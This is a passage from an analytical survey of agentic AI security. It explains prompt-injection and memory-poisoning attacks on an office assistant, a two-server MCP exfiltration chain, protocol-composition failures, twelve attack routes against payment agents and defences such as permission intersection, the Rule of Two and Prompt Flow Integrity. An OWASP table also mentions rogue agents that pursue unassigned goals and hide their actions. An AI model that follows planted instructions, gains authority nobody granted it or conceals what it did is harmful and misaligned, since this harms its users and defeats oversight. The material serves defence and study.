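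In one case, the attacker adjusts the wording of a malicious note so that its embedding resembles those of payment requests. The program calculates the embedding from the text, so the text contains all the information in the embedding, and anyone with the text and the embedding model can calculate it too. A perplexity filter might still miss the note, because it measures only how improbable the wording is. That would be a weakness of this filter, and another program reading the same text might do better.

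A different attacker breaks into the database and alters the stored embedding of an old, genuine note that gives the caterer's closed account. The note now appears in searches where it doesn't belong, but its text hasn't changed, so the filter finds nothing wrong, as Chu's argument implies. The program could catch this attack by recalculating *E*(*t*) and comparing it with the stored embedding.

The March email requires no such tampering. Its false account number is in a politely worded note, and the filter probably lets the note through even though it reads the exact sentence that will cause the harm. Similarly, one detector in the GhostWriter tests caught only 6 percent of polite or factual texts. The separation between layers doesn't explain this failure, because the filter reads the false account number but has no evidence that it is false.

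Only the altered embedding fits the theorem well. A firm would have to test the filter on stored notes to find out what it can catch, because the filter's nominal layer doesn't determine that.

### Two servers that each do their job

Joining the parts of an agent could create a new danger even if every layer had a working defence. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the research lab of the security company Snyk. An agent connects to two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files to a simple text format. A user asks for a summary of a page that contains a hidden instruction. The agent follows the instruction, reads a private file through the second server and uses the first to send the contents to the attacker.

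Every message in this attack has the correct format and both servers do what the agent asks, so testing each server for ordinary bugs would not reveal the problem. The missing rule is that text from the web must not authorise the agent to read a private file and send it out. Neither server can enforce that rule alone, because each handles only part of the sequence. The program that runs the agent could enforce it, but Zheng and colleagues found that none of the protocols they studied assigns this responsibility to anyone.

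OpenClaw's gateway flaws were similar in that each looked routine, but together they gave an attacker control of the computer. Those flaws were programming errors that developers could fix one at a time, whereas in the two-server example both servers may be free of errors.

### Checking joined protocols

Zheng and colleagues' June 2026 analysis covers five protocols: MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), the Agent Communication Protocol, and the Agent Client Protocol. ANP has strong identity checks, and the Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to code editors.

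The researchers used software to help extract the rules from each protocol's documentation, and noted whether developers must, should or may follow each one. They then translated the rules into TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker searched sequences of up to 12 operations, including actions by an attacker, for any state that broke a security requirement. When it found one, it returned the shortest sequence of steps that led there. Where possible, the researchers repeated those steps on real software.

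To study a combination, they joined two models with a bridge, the software that carries data between the two sides, and listed what the bridge could read, write or do. They then checked 43 security obligations across eight combinations, and 30 failed.

| Combination | Obligations | Failed | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | An agent gains authority that nobody granted it |
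| A chain of MCP servers | 7 | 5 | A malicious instruction passes along the chain |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | A request avoids the step that asks for consent |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | The two sides define authority differently |
| Two federations of A2A agents | 4 | 2 | Delegated authority grows between federations |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | A malicious instruction leads to a local action |
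| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified identity doesn't make content safe |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified identity doesn't limit delegation |
| Total | 43 | 30 | |

Zheng and colleagues studied the combination of MCP and A2A in detail, and they group the failures outside it into three types. The first involves hidden intermediaries, such as a server that forwards requests to another server the user doesn't know about. The second arises when the two sides have different rules for consent or authority and the bridge selects one set without notifying anyone. The third comes from treating proof of an agent's identity as if it also made the agent's messages safe or limited what it could delegate.

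In the MCP and A2A case, a malicious tool output reaches the bridge, which then causes an A2A agent to gain authority. Neither side has a complete record of this because the bridge operates outside both logs.

### What the 30 failures prove

The 30 failures show that the protocols' rules permit harmful sequences, but the researchers caution against treating the results as estimates of how common the problems are. The models don't simulate a language model's decisions, so a malicious instruction takes effect whenever the rules allow it, even though a real agent might not follow it. The researchers ran implementation tests for only two of the eight combinations.

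The results also don't cleanly show that safe parts can become unsafe together, because the parts already had flaws. None of the five protocols passed all of its own checks. In the MCP and A2A case, MCP's software let malicious tool outputs through, and A2A set no limit on how far an agent could pass on its authority. Fixing either gap would probably have prevented that sequence. The analysis does show that joining the protocols turned two separate gaps into a new way for an agent to gain authority.

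Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, had already stated the general principle in March. Their "composition safety" principle requires the security properties of each protocol to survive when developers join it to another. For example, a flaw in one protocol must not give any agent *a* in the other more capabilities than it started with:

capabilities(*a*) ⊆ original capabilities(*a*)

At least one protocol's log must also record what the bridge does.

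One of Zheng and Zhang's examples comes closer to a safe part becoming unsafe. Suppose the office assistant's payment tool always requires the owner's approval, but the assistant can also send requests to an outside agent through a protocol with no approval step. If that agent can make the same payment, the assistant can avoid the approval without breaking any of the payment tool's rules. Zheng and Zhang also cite earlier work in which individually secure cryptographic protocols became insecure when combined, so the general claim doesn't depend on agents.

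In *AgentRFC*, 20 of 21 composition requirements failed across five combinations. The June study covers the same five combinations with 29 obligations, of which 20 failed, so the failure rate fell from 95 to 69 percent. The June study isn't independent confirmation, because its first two authors also wrote *AgentRFC*.

The change probably reflects the choice of obligations. Of the 43 obligations in the June study, 31 were about whether joining two protocols opened an attack path, and 12 were about whether the bridge kept to its own limits. Zheng and colleagues don't give separate failure counts for the two kinds. Between 18 and 30 of the 31 attack-path obligations must have failed, so their failure rate could be as high as 97 percent, compared with 70 percent overall.

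Zheng and colleagues also examined who was supposed to provide each control in four of the protocols, and what they found doesn't depend on these rates. Of the 32 gaps they found, 18 were controls that a specification assigned to someone but the software had no means to enforce. ANP's identity check was the only security control with both an owner and working enforcement. No protocol made anyone responsible for the security of a bridge, so a researcher who found a flaw there might not know whom to tell.

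### Twelve routes through agents that handle money

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the security of agents that trade and make payments in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). They listed the agents' main layers, including reasoning, tools, control of keys, communication between agents, settlement of payments, price feeds, identity and legal compliance. For each ordered pair of layers, they asked whether an attacker who compromised the first could cause harm at the second while bypassing the second's defences. They kept the routes with direct evidence and grouped others that recurred in the literature, which left 12.

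| Where the attack starts | Where the harm appears | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Transaction | Malicious text leads the agent to sign a payment |
| Tool | Reasoning | False data leads to a bad decision |
| Tool | Transaction | A tool changes the payment after the agent has decided correctly |
| Prompt | Control of keys | Malicious text gets past the protection around signing keys |
| Model | Authorisation | A backdoor defeats the check on spending |
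| Communication between agents | Market | An opponent exploits the model's biases in a negotiation |
| Colluding agents | Settlement | Dishonest evaluators release money held until delivery |
| Price feed | Portfolio | Small errors build up into a large loss |
| Identity | Market | Fake identities build trust and then manipulate prices |
| Payment protocol | Compliance | Many small payments avoid a reporting threshold |
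| Regulation | Market | A legal gap permits money laundering |
| Supply chain | Every layer | A malicious plugin alters transactions |

The eight layers that Mao and colleagues name form 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs, so the 12 routes can't cover them all. The routes also don't correspond exactly to those pairs, because several of the harms occur in markets, which are not among the eight layers. The 12 routes therefore reflect what the literature covers and how the researchers grouped it, and are not a complete list of ways to attack such an agent.

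Support for the routes varies. Mao and colleagues consider the prompt-to-transaction, tool-to-reasoning, tool-to-transaction and supply-chain routes the most immediate risks, and describe the regulatory and model routes as speculative. But the identity and compliance routes also have only one directly supporting work each. Two people independently assigned layers to a sample of 30 entries. On the 17 entries for which both gave complete answers, they agreed closely on the starting and ending layers, with a score of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

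A firm needs to know where an attack entered as well as where it did harm, because the two tool routes require different checks. If a malicious tool shows the office assistant a false price, comparing the price with another source could expose it. If the tool receives the correct payment request and then changes the account number, checking the assistant's reasoning would reveal nothing, so the payment service would have to confirm that the request it received matched the one the assistant made.

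The survey also gives a clearer example of safe parts that become unsafe together. Many trading agents use similar models, so the same false news story might lead thousands of them to sell at once. Each sale could be within its agent's limits, yet the sales together could cause a crash. Mao and colleagues conclude that controls on individual agents can't prevent this, and recommend market-wide limits.

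### Permissions that can only shrink

Zou and colleagues adopt the composition safety principle and try to meet it in InterSAGE's design. Its four layers, from the bottom, are identity, discovery, trust negotiation and accountability. Each layer relies only on those below it, so a mistake in the negotiation rules can't change the limits in an agent's signed identity card.

When agents *A* and *B* start to work together, the permissions for their session are those that both agents have and that the local policy also allows:

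*S*(session) = *S*(policy) ∩ *S*(*A*) ∩ *S*(*B*)

An intersection contains only what all its sets share, so no policy can add a permission that either agent lacks. Suppose the office assistant may search the web, read the mailbox and make payments, while its research agent may only search the web. If a developer mistakenly wrote a policy that allowed everything, the session would still permit only web searches. A malicious web page could cause the research agent's model to request a payment, but the request would fail.

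The formula also has a drawback. If the office assistant had no permission to search the web itself, the two agents would have no permissions in common, and the session would allow nothing. The firm would have to give the assistant web access just so it could delegate the work.

InterSAGE would prevent an agent from gaining authority through delegation, as happened in the MCP and A2A case, because each agent can pass on only permissions it already has. The attack through two MCP servers would still work against an agent allowed to read files and contact websites. Zou and colleagues treat the misuse of granted permissions as a failure of the model and leave it outside the protocol's scope.

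The caterer fraud belongs in that category. InterSAGE's signed log would prove that the assistant requested the payment, but not that the owner wanted the money to go to that account.

Relying only on lower layers also concentrates risk in the lowest ones. Zou and colleagues assume that the registry issuing identity cards is honest and that the program holding each agent's private key never signs without authorisation. If an attacker took over either, the layers above would rely on false information. So although InterSAGE protects the lower layers from a deceived model, it doesn't protect the agent from a compromised registry.

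### Four defences that each miss half

Chu recommends several independent controls at different layers, each covering for the failures of the others. The word "independent" makes a large difference. If four defences each miss half of all attacks and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all four is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25 percent

If all four miss exactly the same attacks, 50 percent get through, and the last three defences add nothing. Failures can also overlap partly. Suppose that, of 1,000 attacks, 200 are invisible to every defence. To miss half overall, each defence must also miss 300 of the other 800, which is 37.5 percent. If those remaining failures are independent, the number that gets through is:

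200 + 800 × 0.375⁴ ≈ 216

| How the four defences fail | Attacks that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independently | About 63 |
| All miss the same 200 and otherwise fail independently | About 216 |
| All miss the same 500 | 500 |

The result could also be better than 6.25 percent. If one defence caught everything another missed, no attack would get through.

The calculation also assumes that every defence has a chance to catch each attack. Under Chu's theorem, an attack confined to one layer could be detected only by a defence that reads that layer. If that defence missed half of such attacks, half would get through, apart from any that other defences flagged by coincidence. A control at one layer can stop an attack that a control at another layer missed only if the attack leaves evidence, or needs permission, at both layers, so the usual case for layered defence applies to different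 attacks from the theorem.

Measured failures overlap by varying amounts. In Hu and colleagues' tests, 26 percent of standalone malicious tools got past all six scanners. If the scanners had failed independently, only about 17 percent would have got past Bandit and the two scanners made for agent tools, and adding the other three scanners could only have lowered that figure.

In Anthropic's permission experiment, the failures of the automatic check and the human testers were closer to independent. If they had been fully independent, about 100 dangerous commands would have got past both, and 110 did. Neither experiment combined defences for memory, tools, credentials and approval, so neither gives a failure rate for a fully layered agent.

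Defences that share a component are likely to share weaknesses. Mao and colleagues warn that several models checking one another's decisions can all fail if they have the same weakness. Similarly, if a large payment requires several agents' signatures and all the agents use the same underlying model, one malicious text might persuade them all to sign.

Even in the best of these results, the defences protect less well against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If 6.25 percent of attacks get past all four defences, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 48 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

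Four defences against the March email might be a filter on incoming mail, a check before the assistant saves a note, the owner's approval and a comparison with the firm's contact list. The mail filter and the memory check would both examine the same polite sentence, so they would probably fail together. The owner would see a number that came from that sentence. The stranger didn't supply the contact list, so if it held the caterer's real number, the comparison would stop the payment even if the other three defences failed.

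## Using layers to place defences, and the alternatives

An ordinary program compares the account number with the contact list, so this check still works after an attacker has deceived the model. The firm can ask whether its other defences would too.

| Part of the assistant | What it trusts | Worst result if that trust fails | One defence | Does it work once the model is deceived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
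| Model | The supplier trained it honestly | A hidden trigger sends payments to an attacker | Accept weights only from a verified source | No. An honest model can still believe a false email |
| Prompt | Outside text won't override the owner's instructions | A stranger's email gets the assistant to send out the firm's mail | Train the model to rank its sources of instructions | No. The training has already failed |
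| Memory | Saved notes are true | A false account number diverts payments for months | Record each note's source and check it before paying | Yes, if the program records the source itself |
| Tools | Descriptions, code and outputs are honest | A tool copies the firm's mail to an outsider | Run tools in a sandbox with narrow permissions | Yes, but permitted actions can still do harm |
| Orchestration | The research agent reports accurately and keeps to its role | A malicious web page leads to a payment | Accept only a company name and address in its replies | Yes, though the name and address may be false |
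| Credentials | Whoever presents the token may use it | A thief empties the firm's account | Limit each token to one payee, amount and hour | Yes, if the payee's details come from a trusted source |
| Human approval | The owner can recognise a bad request | She authorises a payment to a stranger | Show the contact list's account number beside the requested one | Yes, if the program fills in the screen |

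The defences for the model and the prompt are worth having because they make deception rarer, but they don't limit the damage when it succeeds. Whether the defences in the other rows limit the damage depends more on how the firm builds them than on their layer. For example, a second model that checked each note might be deceived by the same email.

Working through the layers also shows what a single check would miss. The contact list helps with every row in which a false account number could reach a payment request, but it does nothing about a tool that copies the firm's mail or a thief with a stolen token. Chu's minimum set of defences includes output filters, memory controls, sandboxes, signed messages, logs and human review, but it also has nothing that limits what a thief can do with a stolen token.

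### Rules the model can't override

Several of the defences that survive deception are rules that the surrounding program applies to the model's tool requests. The strictest version refuses every call that the firm has not expressly allowed:

allowed(call) = tool is on the list ∧ details satisfy the rule for that tool

For the office assistant, the list might permit calendar entries, emails to addresses in the contact list, and payments of up to 500 euros to accounts in the contact list. The program would block anything else, including any new function the supplier later added to the payment tool.

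A list of forbidden actions has the opposite weakness, because it allows anything its author forgot to include. OpenClaw's list of settings that the model could not change fell behind as developers added new settings. With a list of permitted changes, the model could not have changed a new setting until a developer added it to the list.

In *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun justify such rules by treating the model as an untrusted code generator, so a program must check its output before acting on it. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to a partly trusted human delegate. A firm gives a new bookkeeper a spending limit even if it doesn't suspect fraud, because it expects occasional mistakes and wants to be able to recover from them.

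Each rule needs to run where the information it depends on is available. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, a program that has the operating system enforce a list of permitted capabilities from the moment an agent starts. It can block access to sensitive files, and the model can't override it. But an operating system can't distinguish the caterer's account number from a stranger's when both are text in a permitted network request, so the firm would need a separate rule in the program that handles payments.

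Someone also has to decide in advance what legitimate use looks like, and add each new supplier to the contact list. If the assistant could add suppliers itself, a deceived model could bypass the rule. Even with a well-kept list, a deceived model could pay a genuine supplier money that the firm doesn't owe, on the basis of an invoice.

Researchers have paid less attention to keeping such rules working over time. Of the 50 works that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 11 describe attacks and 12 propose defences, but only two deal with operating agents. They found the literature weak on withdrawing permissions and on controls for agents already in use.

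### Lists of attack types

An analyst can also start from a list of known attacks. On 9 December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, published one for agents, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025). The category names in the table come from Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), and the examples apply them to the office assistant.

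| Category | Example in the office assistant | Where a defence could go |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An email turns a request for a summary into an order to forward mail | Prompt; rules on outgoing mail |
| Tool misuse | The model uses the genuine payment tool to pay a stranger | Tools; payment rules |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A thief uses a copied token | Credentials |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An impostor's email package copies every message | Tools, before installation |
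| Unexpected code execution | Text in a document leads a tool to run an attacker's program | Tools, in a sandbox |
| Memory and context poisoning | The March email leaves a false account number in a note | Memory |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A stranger's message passes as the research agent's report | Orchestration |
| Cascading failures | A false company name spreads from one agent to the next | Several layers |
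| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades the owner to approve a bad payment | Human approval |
| Rogue agents | The assistant pursues a goal nobody gave it and hides what it did | Model; rules outside it |

The list has separate categories for identity and human approval, which MAESTRO's first version and Chu's model both lack. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also connect many of the categories to real incidents, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an assistant leak data. However, the categories overlap. The caterer fraud, for example, begins as memory poisoning in March, becomes tool misuse in May, and succeeds only because the owner trusts what she sees.

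The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) updated its separate list for LLM applications around the start of September. For the first time, it compared the experts' ranking of risks with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said the ranking and the incident record matched most clearly on "excessive agency", which ranks third. The project also received the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help developers enforce rules while an agent runs. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said security should proceed by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled".

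MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, grouped by the attacker's goal. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that it includes prompts that copy themselves, which the email worm Morris II used. The catalogue suits a team that wants to rehearse an attack or recognise one in its logs, but is less useful to a developer deciding which part of the office assistant should check an account number.

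STRIDE is older and more general. Its six categories are spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts usually check each part of a system for all six, so STRIDE can be used alongside layers. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) object in *Securing Agentic AI* that STRIDE treats a system's structure as fixed and can't model an agent's reasoning. The objection is fair, but the March email is still an ordinary case of spoofing, and an analyst using STRIDE could find it by asking who really sent the message. STRIDE would be less helpful in predicting that the assistant would save the claim and act on it two months later.

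### Can one label hide two defences?

Chu argues that lists of attack types lead developers to choose the wrong controls, because attacks with the same label can need different defences. To test this, Chu labelled five documented attacks using OWASP's 2023 list for LLM applications, then assigned each attack to a layer. The last column of the table adds the closest category in the newer agentic list.

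| Attack | Chu's OWASP label | Chu's layer | Defence Chu recommends | Closest agentic category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Postmark impostor | Insecure plugin design | Ecosystem | Compare the package with an approved inventory | Supply chain vulnerabilities |
| A project file that made GitHub Copilot run code | Insecure plugin design | Tool execution | Isolate tool outputs and mark them as untrusted | Unexpected code execution |
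| Malicious documents in a searchable store | Training data poisoning | Memory | Record sources and compare several of them | Memory and context poisoning |
| A jailbreak that spreads between agents | Prompt injection | Coordination | Authenticate agents and use different models | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| A computed string that defeats safety training | Prompt injection | Foundation | Train the model against such strings | Agent goal hijack |

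The first two rows support the claim because a developer who responded to "insecure plugin design" only by checking packages would do nothing to contain a malicious project file that arrived later. The last two rows also support it because a program that authenticates agents would not detect the computed string.

The evidence is narrower than Chu suggests. In the text, Chu counts attacks at three layers as prompt injection, but the table labels one of them as training data poisoning, which leaves two. Chu also chose the label for any attack that OWASP's documents didn't mention. OWASP's newer list would probably put all five attacks in separate categories, so the test mainly shows a weakness in the 2023 edition.

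Layers can fail the same test, and no scheme with seven or ten headings can give every heading a single defence. Chu's ecosystem layer, for example, contains both malicious code and poisoned tool descriptions, but a sandbox can limit only the malicious code.

The better reply to Chu is that lists and layers have different uses. A firm can use a list to decide which dangers to consider first and to check whether it has forgotten any, and use layers to decide where to put a control against each one. OWASP can rank its entries using incidents, whereas layers have no natural rank.

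Chu's own practical advice combines the two, with recipes for seven types of attack whose controls often come from several layers. The recipe for indirect prompt injection consists of a model trained to separate instructions from data, a filter on tool outputs, a sandbox, and confirmation before irreversible actions. Chu adds that an attack could still survive by being saved in memory. A developer using the recipes would start from the type of attack and consider the layers only when choosing controls.

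### Dangerous combinations of abilities

A third approach starts from what the agent can do, rather than from attacks or layers. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identified three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The office assistant has all three, since it reads the firm's mail, including messages from strangers, and can send replies.

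Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turns this idea into a limit. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's text, lists them as processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. "Changing state" includes payments and deletions, so the rule also covers attacks that steal no data. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with human approval.

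Meta borrowed the name from a rule for Chromium, the software on which Google's Chrome browser is built. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes that rule as a ban on combining untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege. A browser developer can satisfy the rule by writing safer code, but while models can still be deceived, an agent's developer must usually remove an ability or add supervision.

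The office firm can apply the Rule of Two quickly, without a threat model. Its assistant has all three properties, so the firm should either keep requiring the owner's approval or divide the work. One assistant could read the mail and draft replies, while another made payments using only details typed by the owner or taken from the contact list.

The limit applies "within a session", which leaves a gap for agents with memory. Suppose in May the owner types the amount of the caterer's invoice herself and asks the assistant to pay it. The assistant uses the account number it saved from the stranger's March email. It has access to the firm's account and can make payments, but it reads no outside content in that session, so it seems to have only two of the properties. The firm could close the gap by treating any note made from an email as an untrustworthy input, but it would need a record of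 each note's source.

The diagram in Conffab's repost marks any two properties as "Safe", but the rule's stated aim is only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection. An agent with two properties could still delete something useful or publish a false statement. The rule also wasn't designed for attacks that don't need to deceive the model, such as the Postmark impostor's code or token theft.

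### Following the data

Data-flow defences let an agent have all three properties but control how untrusted information moves between them. Kim and colleagues' Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) does this with two agents. The trusted agent reads the user's request and has full permissions, but normally does not see untrusted text. The untrusted agent can read that text but has few or no permissions.

If the office assistant used PFI, paying the caterer's invoice would work roughly like this:

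1. The trusted agent searches the mailbox. The program stores the caterer's email separately and gives the agent only a label for it, such as #DATA0.
2. The trusted agent asks for the account number in #DATA0. The untrusted agent reads the email and extracts the number, which the program stores as #DATA1.
3. The trusted agent requests a payment to #DATA1 without having seen the number itself.
4. Before making the payment, the program detects that untrusted data is about to enter a privileged action. It shows the owner the number and its source, and asks whether to continue.

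An instruction hidden in the email could mislead the untrusted agent, but that agent has no access to the payment tool. When the trusted agent needs to follow outside text, such as an installation guide, the program asks the user whether to trust that text, and the trusted agent reads it only if the user agrees.

Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions for the agent, from data injection, such as the March email, in which the text contains false information that the agent uses. Resistance to one doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks involving email, banking and similar tools, prompt injections succeeded against an ordinary agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 12.4 percent of tasks, and data injections succeeded in 38.1 percent.

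The table compares PFI with an ordinary agent on 97 AgentDojo tasks and 19 tasks involving files on a computer.

| Measure | AgentDojo: ordinary agent | AgentDojo: PFI | File tasks: ordinary agent | File tasks: PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 81.4% | 61.9% | 89.5% | 68.4% |
| Tasks completed with no successful attack | 12.4% | 61.9% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Tasks in which an attack succeeded | 81.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
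| Alerts to the user per task | 0 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Average cost per task | 1.6 cents | 3.0 cents | 0.8 cents | 2.9 cents |

PFI completed about a quarter fewer tasks than the ordinary agent in both tests. Most of the additional failures occurred because the model misused the labels or asked the untrusted agent badly formed questions. The models date from 2024, so the gap might be smaller with newer ones. Kim and colleagues suggest training models to work with the labels.

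In calculating the zero attack rate, Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever PFI alerted the user, because the user might refuse. In the caterer's case, PFI would show the owner the stranger's account number and its source, but she could still approve the payment. Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, so a real owner might let many such attacks through. PFI is stronger against hidden instructions, because it keeps them from the trusted agent unless the user agrees to trust them.

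Kim and colleagues also report no false alarms, but they define a false alarm as an alert about trusted data or an unprivileged action. An alert about the caterer's genuine invoice would therefore count as correct, even though the payment was harmless. On AgentDojo, PFI raised 64 percent fewer alerts than a system that prompted the user about every tool call. Users can reduce the number further by permanently trusting a source. But if the owner permanently trusted the whole shared mailbox, the stranger's email would no longer cause an alert.

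CaMeL, a related design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses one model to turn the user's request into a program before that model sees any outside content. A second model with no tools extracts details from that content. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before each tool call. A malicious email can therefore change a value in the program but can't add a step.

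Both designs depend on trustworthy tools. Kim and colleagues assume that every tool works correctly and leave supply-chain attacks to other defences. For example, PFI would not have stopped the Postmark impostor's package from copying the firm's emails. The layered table would at least have prompted the firm to ask who wrote the tool's code.

### Taxonomies with several dimensions

Some researchers have combined these approaches by describing each threat in several ways at once. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, use four dimensions, which they write as:

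*T* = ⟨*S*, *B*, *P*, *A*⟩

*S* is the affected part of the system, *B* is the boundary through which the attack enters or spreads, *P* is the security property it violates, and *A* is the kind of agent system in which researchers have tested it. Each dimension can have several values. For example, the March email affects the agent's memory, enters from its environment, and violates the integrity of its knowledge.

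Baek and colleagues compare three experiments to show why one dimension isn't enough. AgentDojo's malicious tool outputs and AiTM's altered messages both affect an agent's reasoning, so a scheme that considered only the affected part would group them together, even though they enter through different boundaries. A scheme that considered only the boundary would group AiTM with MAMA because both involve messages between agents, but AiTM changes what agents do, while MAMA measures leaks of personal information.

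Recording *A* separates threats that researchers have tested in a particular setting from those that people have only described. Of 22 experimental studies that released code, data or other materials, 16 tested single agents and six tested groups of agents. Baek and colleagues warn that these counts describe the studies they selected, not the whole field.

The extra detail makes the scheme harder to use as a checklist. Choosing one of eight affected parts, one of seven boundaries and one of eight security properties gives 448 possible combinations, before considering the kind of system. Baek and colleagues make this manageable by grouping the threats into 32 families, but some of these overlap. For example, stolen tokens appear under both abuse of authority and compromised infrastructure.

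The four dimensions also leave out the order of events. They can record that an attack involved both memory and a payment, but not that the assistant saved a note in March and used it in May. Chen and colleagues include time as the stage of development or use, which is one of their six dimensions. The others are the trust boundary, the agent's capabilities, the place of the control, the type of failure and the strength of the evidence. Knowing the stage would help the firm decide whether to prevent a problem when designing the assistant or watch for it afterwards, but it wouldn't show the gap between March and May either.

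### Does layered analysis find more threats?

Researchers can measure a defence such as PFI by attacking an agent with and without it. A layered framework is harder to test because its results depend on who uses it.

Zambare and colleagues applied MAESTRO's seven layers to an agent that monitors a computer network and suggests responses to problems. They identified ten threats and scored each from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation. Multiplying the three gave a risk score:

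*R* = *P* × *I* × *E*

Resource exhaustion, in which an attacker overloads the agent, received the highest possible score of 27. To test this, the researchers replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second. The agent normally updated its display every seven or eight seconds. The attack lengthened this interval, but the amount is unclear because one passage gives a roughly thirteenfold increase and another gives a rise from five or six seconds to 13.

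In a second scenario, the researchers tampered with the agent's log of past events to corrupt its memory. They conclude that the results confirm that MAESTRO is useful for identifying threats in practice.

The flood test shows that the threat was real, but not that MAESTRO helped anyone find it. The test compared an agent under attack with the same agent in normal use, rather than comparing analyses done with and without layers. Engineers knew about denial-of-service attacks long before agents existed, and denial of service is one of STRIDE's six categories.

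The scores were also little help in setting priorities. Zambare and colleagues give a score of 9 as an example of a high priority, and all ten threats scored at least 9.

The paper's placement of threats also raises doubts about consistency, because two of its tables give each of the ten threats a main layer but differ on four of them.

| Threat | Main layer in the first table | Main layer in the second table |
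|---|---|---|
| Manipulated instructions | 7, agent ecosystem | 3, agent frameworks |
| Manipulated memory | 1, foundation models | 3, agent frameworks |
| Supply-chain compromise | 6, security and compliance | 2, data operations |
| Exploitation of several agents | 7, agent ecosystem | 3, agent frameworks |

Neither table puts manipulated memory in data operations, where MAESTRO's first version would probably place stored notes. The disagreements matter because Zambare and colleagues also assign defences by layer. They recommend isolating memory at layer 2 and checking the agent's plans at layer 3. A developer who followed the second table could therefore check the plans but leave the memory open to tampering.

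Clearer definitions might help, since the two people who assigned attacks to layers in the survey by Mao, Wang and colleagues agreed closely. But other researchers had already described those attacks, whereas an analyst examining a new system has to notice the threats first.

Raw counts of threats can't settle the matter either. Zambare and colleagues cite earlier work that used STRIDE to find 34 threats in an infotainment system, but that number is hard to interpret without another method's result for the same system. In a fair comparison, several groups of analysts would examine the same agent, some using layers, some an attack list and some neither. Researchers would then count the real threats each group found, the false ones it reported and how many its members agreed on. They would also need to attack the agent with each group's defences in place, because a longer list of threats is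 useful only if it leads to a safer agent.
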